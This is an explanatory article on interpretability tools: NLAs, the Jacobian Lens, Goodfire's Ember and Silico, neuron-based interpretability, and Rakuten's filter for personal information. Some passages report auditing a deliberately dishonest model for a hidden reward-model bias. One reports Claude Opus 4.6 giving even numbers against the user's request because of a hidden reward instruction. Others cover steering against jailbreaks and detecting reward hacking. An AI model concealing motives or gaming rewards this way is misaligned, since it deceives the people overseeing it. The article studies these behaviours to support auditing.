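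Anthropic reports in its announcement that auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The relative improvement is large, but auditors with an NLA still failed in most attempts.

The researchers also had advantages that a real auditor would lack. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions named individual biases but not the motive behind them. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it. This change is reasonable but probably favours the new tool.

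The source of the information is also unclear. The verbalizer began as a copy of the dishonest model, so its weights already contained traces of the made-up documents. It may have decoded the motive from the activation, or it may have identified the situation and inferred the rest from information in its weights. Either could help an auditor, but only the first would show what the model was representing at that moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains.

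Some descriptions are plainly wrong. The one for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks concern the text the model had read, and a false claim about its reasoning is much harder to catch. The outside robustness study therefore avoids calling even an implausible description false. If an NLA describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, the model probably wasn't thinking about dogs, but nobody can rule that out.

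The computation required is another obstacle. Reinforcement learning for the NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, or about 576 processor-hours. An NLA generates around 500 tokens to describe each activation, so applying it to every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about 5 million tokens.

Anthropic released the training code and NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, according to a commenter on Hacker News. Outsiders quickly trained NLAs for smaller models. Caleb DeLeeuw did so for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, and Andy Xu made one for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neuronpedia's staff found Xu's NLA surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not get it to show the model planning a rhyme.

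### What the Jacobian Lens computes

The Jacobian Lens, which followed in July 2026, also turns activations into words, but without a second language model. It produces a ranked list of tokens that an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

It improves on the logit lens, an older method that multiplies an activation from an earlier layer by $W_U$, the matrix that normally turns a model's last activation into scores for the next token. This works only if both layers represent concepts in the same way.

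Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first measure how changes at the earlier layer carry through to the last one. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output number moves when each input number changes slightly. They compute one for an activation $\mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, with the final activation at the same or a later token $t'$ as the output, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

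$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial\,\mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, the software multiplies it by $J_\ell$, rescales the result as the model would, and applies $W_U$. Averaging across prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt and leaves the activation's general tendency to produce certain words.

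Suppose an activation is $(1, 2)$, and the final layer uses the first number for "spider" and the second for "web". The logit lens scores the words 1 and 2 and returns "web". If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ swaps them too, giving $(2, 1)$, and the Jacobian Lens returns "spider".

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither number appeared in Claude's output.

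The main experiment tested whether these readings affect what the model says. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

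The researchers then split a fuller representation of each concept into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same overall strength.

Some of this success comes from the method itself. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so a link with the model's reports is to be expected, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The silent arithmetic is less open to this objection because the model never had to output "nine". Gurnee and colleagues also compare these representations to a "global workspace", a theory of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning, but they take no position on whether a model has experiences.

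The press was less careful, and *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jokes about headlines claiming that Anthropic had found consciousness. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and calls the lens a useful advance whether or not the comparison with the brain holds up. Its author's views on machine consciousness barely changed.

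### Trouble on small models and better lenses

Results on smaller models have been mixed. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a failed replication, reports that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2. Neuronpedia's staff noticed that swaps on small models easily went too far unless they edited fewer layers. Size may not be the only reason, since the Jacobian has little to correct if a model's layers already represent concepts in much the same way.

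Mistakes in the code can also produce plausible results. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts, all of which returned plausible numbers. Only a comparison with a published lens exposed the errors. Ready-made lenses are therefore a useful reference even for people who can write their own. Neuronpedia offers them as free downloads and had lenses for 36 models by July. The method is simple enough that *JLence* reimplements it from the description and runs it on a Mac.

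Outside researchers have also tried to fix limitations of the original lens. It has one direction per token, so it has no single direction for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, whose name takes several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. Readings from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise, and *R-Lens* describes a variant that does better at early layers. The variant gave no advantage on the smallest models tested but helped on all the others, with larger gains on larger models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives when an averaged Jacobian comes close to the best possible linear reading, and uses the analysis to design another improved lens.

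Neuronpedia released its own version, the J++ Lens, on 15 October 2026, and describes it as a "Better Jacobian Lens". *U-Space* (2026), a paper by other researchers, uses the lens to study when and why language models become uncertain.

### What stayed closed

Anthropic did not release Claude's weights, or the NLAs and Jacobian Lenses it fitted to Claude. Outsiders can view saved examples, including attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia, but cannot run the tools on a Claude model. Fitting a Jacobian Lens requires access to a model's internal computations, and Anthropic's paid API returns only the model's output.

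Outsiders can test the methods on Gemma, Llama or Qwen, but they have to trust Anthropic's findings about Claude, including those from its NLA checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Even findings about Claude's visible behaviour can be hard to confirm. In one NLA experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a hidden instruction offered a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number, and the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had represented the reward internally. But the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour with the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

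## Goodfire's Ember interface and the products that replaced it

Anthropic's paid interface returns only Claude's output. Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024, let developers read and change the features of two of Meta's open Llama models through its Ember programming interface. Ember's public interface lasted little more than a year. Goodfire now sells a research tool called Silico to companies that train their own models. Some of its researchers argue that people can read a model's neurons without sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the technology behind Ember.

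### What developers could do with Ember

Goodfire ran the models on its own machines with an SAE attached to each, and developers controlled the features from their own code. They could look for features on an interactive map that placed similar ones close together. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) points out clusters for biomedical knowledge, programming, and the sounds and letters of words.

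Finding the right feature in a model of this size is hard, and guessing the right strength is harder. In Ember's Auto Steer mode, the developer described the desired behaviour in a short prompt, and the software chose the features and set their strengths.

A month before the launch, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had set out the commercial case in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He argued that a company with ten groups of customers could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. He also argued that a slider could make answers slightly more concise, whereas prompts tend to force a choice between concise and not concise. This understates what prompting can do, since a prompt can also ask for an answer of about fifty words. Ho accepted that steering cannot teach a model new facts and recommended fine-tuning for that.

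The launch material also showed how steering can go wrong. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening its feature for talking like a pirate.

| Strength | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| About 0.5 | Full pirate style |
| 0.6 | Pirate style, with most facts right but the galaxy's size wrong |
| 1.0 | Many wrong facts, some of them in nautical units |
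| 1.4 | No correct facts |

In this example the useful range was very narrow. Claude rated each answer for coherence and pirate style, and still gave a high score at 1.4 because nobody had asked it to check the facts. McGrath and colleagues cite this as a warning about using language models to evaluate steering.

### Steering against jailbreaks

Goodfire was particularly keen on conditional steering, in which the software changes one feature only when another is active. To resist jailbreaks, it looks for a jailbreak pattern and then turns up a feature for refusing. If $f_J$ is the strength of the jailbreak feature, $\tau$ a threshold and $\mathbf{d}_R$ the direction for refusal, a simple version of the rule is

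$$\mathbf{x}' = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_R & \text{if } f_J > \tau \\ \mathbf{x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method should leave ordinary requests unchanged, which avoids much of the damage that constant steering does. Goodfire claimed in its launch post that the method could drastically increase a model's resistance to jailbreaks without affecting performance, latency or cost. The company tested the steered model on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset.

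Such prompts show how often the model refuses an attack, but not how often it refuses an innocent request. These false alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are jailbreaks, and the detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. It will stop 95 jailbreaks and trigger refusals on 999 harmless requests, so more than 90% of the refusals will be mistakes.

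### Classifiers and early customers

Developers could also use features to classify text without changing the model's output. In Goodfire's example, a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) judged the sentiment of financial texts from three features of the smaller Llama, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree was right 75% of the time with little tuning. How good that is depends on the mix of sentiments in the data. If 60% of the texts were neutral, for example, always answering "neutral" would be right 60% of the time.

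Goodfire named Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, and the AI testing groups Apollo Research and Haize Labs among Ember's early users. It said its early partners' work included improving scores on safety benchmarks, studying specialised scientific models and examining how models handle personal information. Rakuten later put a related method into production.

The jailbreak and classifier results are Goodfire's own. The main independent comparisons of steering and prompting mostly used Gemma models. In AxBench, prompting far outperformed steering, but Jørgensen and Hansen, who chose their features more carefully, mostly closed the gap in how well the answers included the intended concept. Neither study used Ember, so neither tested how well Auto Steer chose its features.

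### Removing harmful features

Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered the models' inputs and outputs. McGrath and colleagues report that about 30% of the smaller model's features and 3.5% of the larger one's were missing from the service. Those figures include dead features, which never fire, so they don't show how many features Goodfire considered harmful. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAEs had learned from real users' conversations with chatbots.

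Removing a feature from the menu leaves the concept in the model. Removal makes misuse through steering harder, but it also takes away features that could help a company detect malicious behaviour. Goodfire let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features.

### The SAEs that Goodfire opened

Goodfire published the weights of both SAEs on 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after launching Ember. It said these were the same SAEs that powered the service, and that it hoped releasing them would speed up research on large open models.

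According to Goodfire's documentation, the SAE for the larger model takes its input from layer 50 and has an average of 121 features active at a time. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million chatbot conversations, so it is well suited to studying how a chat model behaves. But it covers only one layer, while Google DeepMind's suites let researchers follow a concept through a whole model. A single SAE is also a compromise between uses. McGrath and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer features, and fewer active at once, were better for steering, and expected larger ones to be better for classification.

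The documentation referred readers to Ember for the feature labels. People who downloaded the weights could run the SAE, but without Ember they would have had to work out for themselves what each numbered feature meant.

There is some indirect evidence of demand from researchers. Neuronpedia added the larger model and its SAE in November 2025 "by popular demand", and noted that this was just in time for people answering reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Some of them presumably wanted to run extra experiments on a bigger model. The documentation shows a count of direct downloads for only one month, when there were five. That count excludes anyone using the SAE through Neuronpedia.

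Goodfire also released SAEs for other kinds of model, including one for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo that it used in Paint With Ember, a public application for making images. By August 2025, it had added SAEs for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the DNA model Evo 2.

### Why the interface closed

In April 2025, Goodfire added a note to the top of the launch post describing Ember as a general-purpose platform for many kinds of AI model, and the two Llamas as an early application. In a notice dated February 2026 on Ho's post about steering, Goodfire announced, without giving a reason, that the SAE demo interface and API "have been deprecated".

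The most likely explanation is a change of business, though this is an inference. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, published on 5 February 2026, announced a new funding round and described the company's main product as a "model design environment" for training, debugging and monitoring models. The company said it worked "deeply and selectively" with partners building high-stakes or frontier systems. A public service for two ageing Llama models fits poorly with that plan. It needs expensive hardware even when few people are using it, and a developer experimenting with a model's tone will pay far less than a company with a failing medical model.

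Weak steering results may also have contributed. By then, researchers had repeatedly found that steering models with SAE features worked less well than prompting them. But Goodfire has not said that this affected its decision, and it continued to work on steering by other methods.

Users lost a supported service that included Auto Steer, conditional steering and Goodfire's own labels. Programs that depended on Ember needed rewriting, as did Goodfire's example notebooks for it.

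The weights remained available because Goodfire had published them thirteen months earlier. Neuronpedia had also written new labels for the larger SAE, and by late November 2025 it offered steering and a search for the features most active on a given text. Neuronpedia still hosted the SAE after July 2026, on its page *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*.

The replacement is more limited than Ember. When Neuronpedia introduced batch requests for the model, it accepted up to four prompts at a time, each up to 256 tokens long. Researchers who need more can run the model and SAE themselves, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, before the SAE is loaded. The published SAE also omits the features that Goodfire judged harmful, so researchers still depend on the company for those.

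### Silico, a research agent for companies

Goodfire launched Silico in 2026 for organisations that train or fine-tune their own models. An AI agent plans and runs experiments on the customer's model and reports the results. Goodfire advertises Silico as a way to find spurious patterns a model has learned, diagnose problems such as undertraining, and fix failures before they reach users.

Suppose a hospital's image classifier performs well in tests because scans of sick patients come from a different machine, and the model has learned to recognise the machine. Silico's agent could look for signs of this in the activations and suggest changes to the training data. Ember's users changed how someone else's model responded, whereas a Silico customer wants to know whether its own model relies on the right evidence.

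Silico began as an internal tool at Goodfire. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per seat a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Goodfire's co-founder Dan Balsam. Goodfire's consulting projects, in which its research engineers work directly with a customer, can easily cost seven figures. Silico turns some of the expertise from consulting into software that Goodfire can sell to more customers, although those without interpretability experience may still want help judging whether the conclusions of Silico's agent are right.

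Outsiders gain less from Silico than they did from Ember, because Goodfire grants access on request and customers' findings about their own models will usually remain private. According to the podcast, Goodfire planned special prices and grants for safety researchers, which could make Silico more useful for public research.

### Investors and the talks with OpenAI

Goodfire has announced $207 million in funding over three rounds, and its products changed considerably between them.

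| Date | Product or research | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ember for two Llama models | $7 million, led by Lightspeed |
| January 2025 | Open SAEs for the same models | |
| April 2025 | Ember recast as a general platform | $50 million, led by Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Notice that the SAE interface was deprecated | $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, led by B Capital |
| Later in 2026 | Silico, then research on readable neurons | Reported talks with OpenAI |

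Goodfire's first funding round, reported by The Cognitive Revolution, was meant to help turn interpretability research on open models into a product. By the second round, Ember was Goodfire's "flagship" platform, and part of the money was for developing it. Anthropic invested in that round, but Goodfire did not disclose the size of its stake. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors in the third round, although its list ended with "and others".

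By then Goodfire was using results from work with partners to attract investors. It reported halving a language model's hallucination rate through interpretability-guided training, and finding a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a model built by the company Prima Mente. Ember may have helped Goodfire win attention and partners, but these results came from later, more specialised work.

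In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire at a price more than four times its February valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer about a possible acquisition or partnership, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Also in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards.

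According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. Cammarata had spent months studying whether people can understand a model by reading its neurons, a question that most of the field considered settled.

### The claim that networks are already clean

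Most SAE research starts from the idea that neurons are hard to read because a model represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for this. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate the concepts.

Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Cammarata and others studied in early interpretability research. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep networks learn. After that, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

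Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, and a larger one several neurons for different kinds of car. This result doesn't fit the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts together when it runs out of neurons, which predicts that the small versions would be especially confusing.

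Another part reinterprets a famous example that Cammarata helped discover in 2019, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature into a group of dog neurons to store it for later. Cammarata now thinks the network was not storing the car, because no later neuron read that combination back out.

The evidence on language models is less complete. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which they call its two poles. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

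Poles come from the way neurons work in many current models. A neuron multiplies two numbers, each computed from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ that enters the block:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the left-hand factor acts as a gate. When $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x} = 3$, the gate is about 2.86, and a $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ of 2 or −2 gives an activation of 5.7 or −5.7. When $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x} = -3$, the gate is nearly closed, and the same values of $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ give an activation with a magnitude of only about 0.3. The block then adds the activation $a$ times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions and may occur on different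 texts.

Many neurons still react to things that look unrelated. Cammarata's main explanation is that a neuron grows new branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then learned "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that the network had combined two unrelated concepts.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for ships and trains has one job if "travel" counts as one, but not under a stricter definition. Cammarata admits this, adds that the figure also depends on how many weak activations are included, and advises treating it as a rough guide.

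### The tests in Goodfire's neuron paper

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few specialised groups of neurons. Goodfire published the paper on 10 November with an online neuron atlas for exploring the results.

The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what caused each neuron to fire and how later parts of the model used its output. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the others.

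Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A language model that saw only a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The test was easier than it sounds because the comparison passages were random text. Random passages seldom mention Colorado, so a description such as "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron fired only on mentions of the state's weather.

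A harder test required predicting how strongly the neuron activated on each token. The researchers switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predictions repaired 73% as much as restoring the real strong activations would. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and restoring its real strong activations undid 0.008 of that, the predictions would undo about 0.006. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the agents understood what activates those neurons.

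The paper acknowledges that some neurons do have several functions. Its argument also weakens the case for the SAEs on which Goodfire built Ember, so the company was not simply defending that product, though it had already stopped offering it.

### Objections to the neuron results

The sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each must keep on a token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

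The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. Google recommends SAEs with 30 to 60 active features for most work on a smaller Gemma 3. Without SAEs, there may be much more to read on each token, though the comparison is loose because SAEs lose information.

Goodfire's own figure also looks less impressive when it covers more of the model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

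In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens before they reach the experts. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry will look like a chemistry neuron. inneratom-ai had not yet tested whether this is also true of Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends less on the token itself.

These results limit the claim that neurons are sparse, but they provide little evidence about whether each neuron has a clear meaning. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if every one had a readable description. inneratom-ai planned a separate study of labels to test the 90% estimate.

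Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, found partial support for Goodfire's view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promoted the word "John". Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

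Shone and Dunlap then tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had the same weakness in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, so switching from SAEs to neurons may change little for a company that already has labelled examples.

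### What this would mean for released SAEs

SAEs and transcoders for MLP blocks are the most likely to be replaced, because the neurons they reinterpret are inside those blocks. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, had already shown in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons could be sparse and faithful to the model. If this works across many models, people could draw attribution graphs for any open-weight model without waiting for someone to train transcoders on every layer.

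The case against SAEs on the residual stream is weaker. Every layer writes to this stream, so it may have to carry many more concepts than it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts probably share space there, even though packing them into MLP neurons would create too much interference. Goodfire's published SAE for the larger Llama reads the residual stream, as do many of Google DeepMind's. Readable neurons would show what each block adds to the stream, but researchers might still want an SAE to describe everything the stream contains at a given point.

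Neurons come with a model's open weights, so outsiders who use them would no longer need a laboratory to spend months training SAEs. They would still need descriptions of millions of neurons, which take AI agents a lot of work to produce. Goodfire's atlas and Neuronpedia's neuron pages both make some of that work available.

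## Rakuten's filter for personal information

Rakuten, one of Goodfire's early customers, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on live traffic. The company, whose services include shopping, travel and mobile phones, launched a platform of AI agents in July 2025. Messages to an agent may include the user's name, address, phone number or email address. Rakuten wanted to remove these details before a message reached the outside companies that provide some of its models, so it built a filter with Goodfire for messages in English and Japanese.

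Staff of both companies described the system in October 2025 in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, calling it the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for a language model. Nearly everything public about the filter comes from Goodfire, which sold it, and Rakuten, which bought it. Nobody else can repeat the main test because it used private messages.

### How the filter reads a message

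Suppose a customer writes "Send the tickets to Hanako Sato at hanako@example.com". A copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B processes the message, but a different model writes the reply. The filter needs only Llama's activations. In the tests, the software cut messages into sections of up to 128 tokens, with an overlap of 32. Activations tend to grow over a long text, which can cause a probe to make errors, so short sections help.

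For each token, the filter takes the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the end of layer 12. The SAE's encoder turns this activation $\mathbf{x}$ into 32,768 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a classifier $C$ uses those to label the token:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{label} = C(\mathbf{f})$$

The TopK rule here keeps the strongest values across a whole section of text, so some tokens keep more features than others. With an average of two features per token, a three-token section keeps its six strongest values, and four of them might belong to a surname. The filter doesn't need to rebuild the activation, so it doesn't use the SAE's decoder.

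The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. One tree might check whether a surname feature is strong and then whether a company feature is active, to distinguish a person called Sato from a company of that name. The possible labels are personal name, address, phone number, email address and none.

Goodfire's Mark Bissell said in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that Rakuten needed a label for every token so it could remove personal details precisely. A simpler classifier could have flagged Hanako Sato's whole message, but Rakuten would still have had to find the name and email address in it. Bissell also said that the way Llama splits Japanese text into tokens caused many bugs.

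### Training on invented messages

Rakuten did not want anyone to train a classifier on the personal details of customers that the filter is supposed to protect, so the team used synthetic messages written by a language model. Goodfire trained the SAE on unlabelled English and Japanese web text, froze it, and then trained the random forest on its features.

Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real messages while building the probes, so it could not predict how those messages would differ from the invented ones. For example, if the invented messages usually introduced a phone number with "my number is", a classifier might learn to detect that phrase and miss a number that a customer pasted in without it.

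The team measured this risk with three test sets. The first resembled the training data. The second added invented messages that were closer to Rakuten's traffic in format and in how often each kind of detail appeared. The third contained real messages, which varied more in format and length.

The team mainly compared recall, the share of personal details that a method finds. It counted an exact match if the method marked exactly the right tokens, and a partial match if the method marked at least half of those tokens as personal information of any kind. For example, marking only four tokens of an eight-token address would count as a partial match.

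| Tokens the method marks | Exact match | Partial match | Address tokens left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| All eight and the next word | No | Yes | 0 |
| Five of the eight | No | Yes | 3 |
| Three of the eight | No | No | 5 |

Both scores are imperfect measures of privacy. A method loses credit on the exact score if it removes one extra harmless word, but still gets full credit on the partial score if it leaves three tokens of someone's address in the message.

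### Why the SAE probe beat other probes

The activation probe in the comparison skips the SAE and classifies $\mathbf{x}$ directly. Goodfire also trained attention probes, which learn how much weight to give to different tokens in a passage. The SAE probe had better recall than all of these. It also lost the least accuracy when the messages changed from invented to real, while the activation probe lost the most and the attention probes fell in between.

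Goodfire was surprised, since Smith and colleagues had found that SAE probes transferred worse than linear probes to unfamiliar prompts. It suggests several reasons for the difference:

- The gap between invented and real messages may have been larger than the gaps in earlier tests.
- The SAE had only 8 features for each number in the activation, compared with 32 in most earlier work, so it may have split concepts less finely.
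- Earlier tests classified whole prompts, and this one classified tokens.
- Many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

There is some evidence for the last of these. On invented messages, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixed-language set, but not in English. However, Goodfire used different SAEs for these comparisons, and a different version of Llama for Japanese, so language was not the only thing that changed.

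In the podcast interview, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, attributed the result largely to noisy data. The team had tested this by mislabelling between 1% and 50% of the personal details in the training set, and the SAE probes generally still performed better. But these errors only swapped one kind of personal information for another. Confusing phone numbers with email addresses matters little in a filter that removes both, whereas training it on text with unmarked phone numbers could teach it to let them through. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested wrong labels, on whole texts, and found no benefit from SAE probes on average, so noise alone is unlikely to explain Rakuten's result.

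The choice of classifier may also have played a part. Goodfire used XGBoost for the raw activations, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting earlier mistakes. Each split in a tree usually tests one number, which suits SAE features better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which can weigh all the numbers together, but chose XGBoost because it performed better. If the team based that choice on results from invented messages, a simpler probe might still have transferred better to real ones.

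The result does not seem to hold for most other tasks. Deng said that Goodfire had often found probes on raw activations better than SAE probes, including on tasks with good data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same under artificial conditions where every label is correct. Its simple probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 at detecting the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a method's detections that are right. The benchmark does not involve a move from invented to real data, so it does not show whether SAEs help with that. Goodfire used activation probes in its own work on detecting when models cheat at their tasks, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

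### A smaller model did as well or better

For its other baseline, the team fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model than Llama 3.1 8B, on the invented messages to label tokens directly. DeBERTa equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. A standard method without interpretability was therefore at least as accurate, and it should also be cheaper to run because the model is so much smaller.

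Goodfire acknowledges this in the research post, where it says that in some contexts people shouldn't choose a probe over a fine-tuned model. Its marketing is less careful. *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* claims "best-in-class recall" for the filter and omits DeBERTa.

Goodfire argues that probes are easy to add. Once Llama has read a message, a company can run many probes on the same activations with almost no extra computation, and adding a probe doesn't change the existing ones. To extend a fine-tuned model, engineers have to either train it further and check that it still does its original job, or run another model alongside it.

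How much this matters depends on the number of checks. Suppose that reading a message takes 1 unit of compute with DeBERTa and 10 with Llama, and that probes add almost nothing. Checking only for personal information would then take a tenth as much compute with DeBERTa as with Llama. Twenty separate checks would take 20 units with twenty fine-tuned DeBERTa models, but only about 10 with Llama and its probes. The system that Rakuten and Goodfire described has a single purpose, so on these numbers Rakuten would save compute by using Llama and probes only if it added many more checks.

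This argument also applies to probes without an SAE. An SAE adds readable features, which could show an engineer that the filter relies on signs of an address rather than a quirk of the invented messages. Goodfire reports that the features its probe used were very interpretable in early investigations, but it did not publish those results.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model for finding and masking personal information. A company with Rakuten's problem could now start from it instead of training DeBERTa or an SAE.

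### Cost and accuracy against language-model judges

Many companies ask a language model whether a text contains something. When the team prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find personal information, its F1 was 51%. The SAE probe, which used the same model's activations, reached 96%.

Goodfire takes this as a sign that a model's activations contain a lot of information that is hard to extract by prompting. But the probe differs from the prompted model in two ways, because it reads the activations and was also trained on labelled examples. DeBERTa's result suggests that training accounts for much of the gain, and Goodfire itself notes that fine-tuning can work well on this task.

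F1 also gives equal weight to two errors that were not equally serious for Rakuten. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

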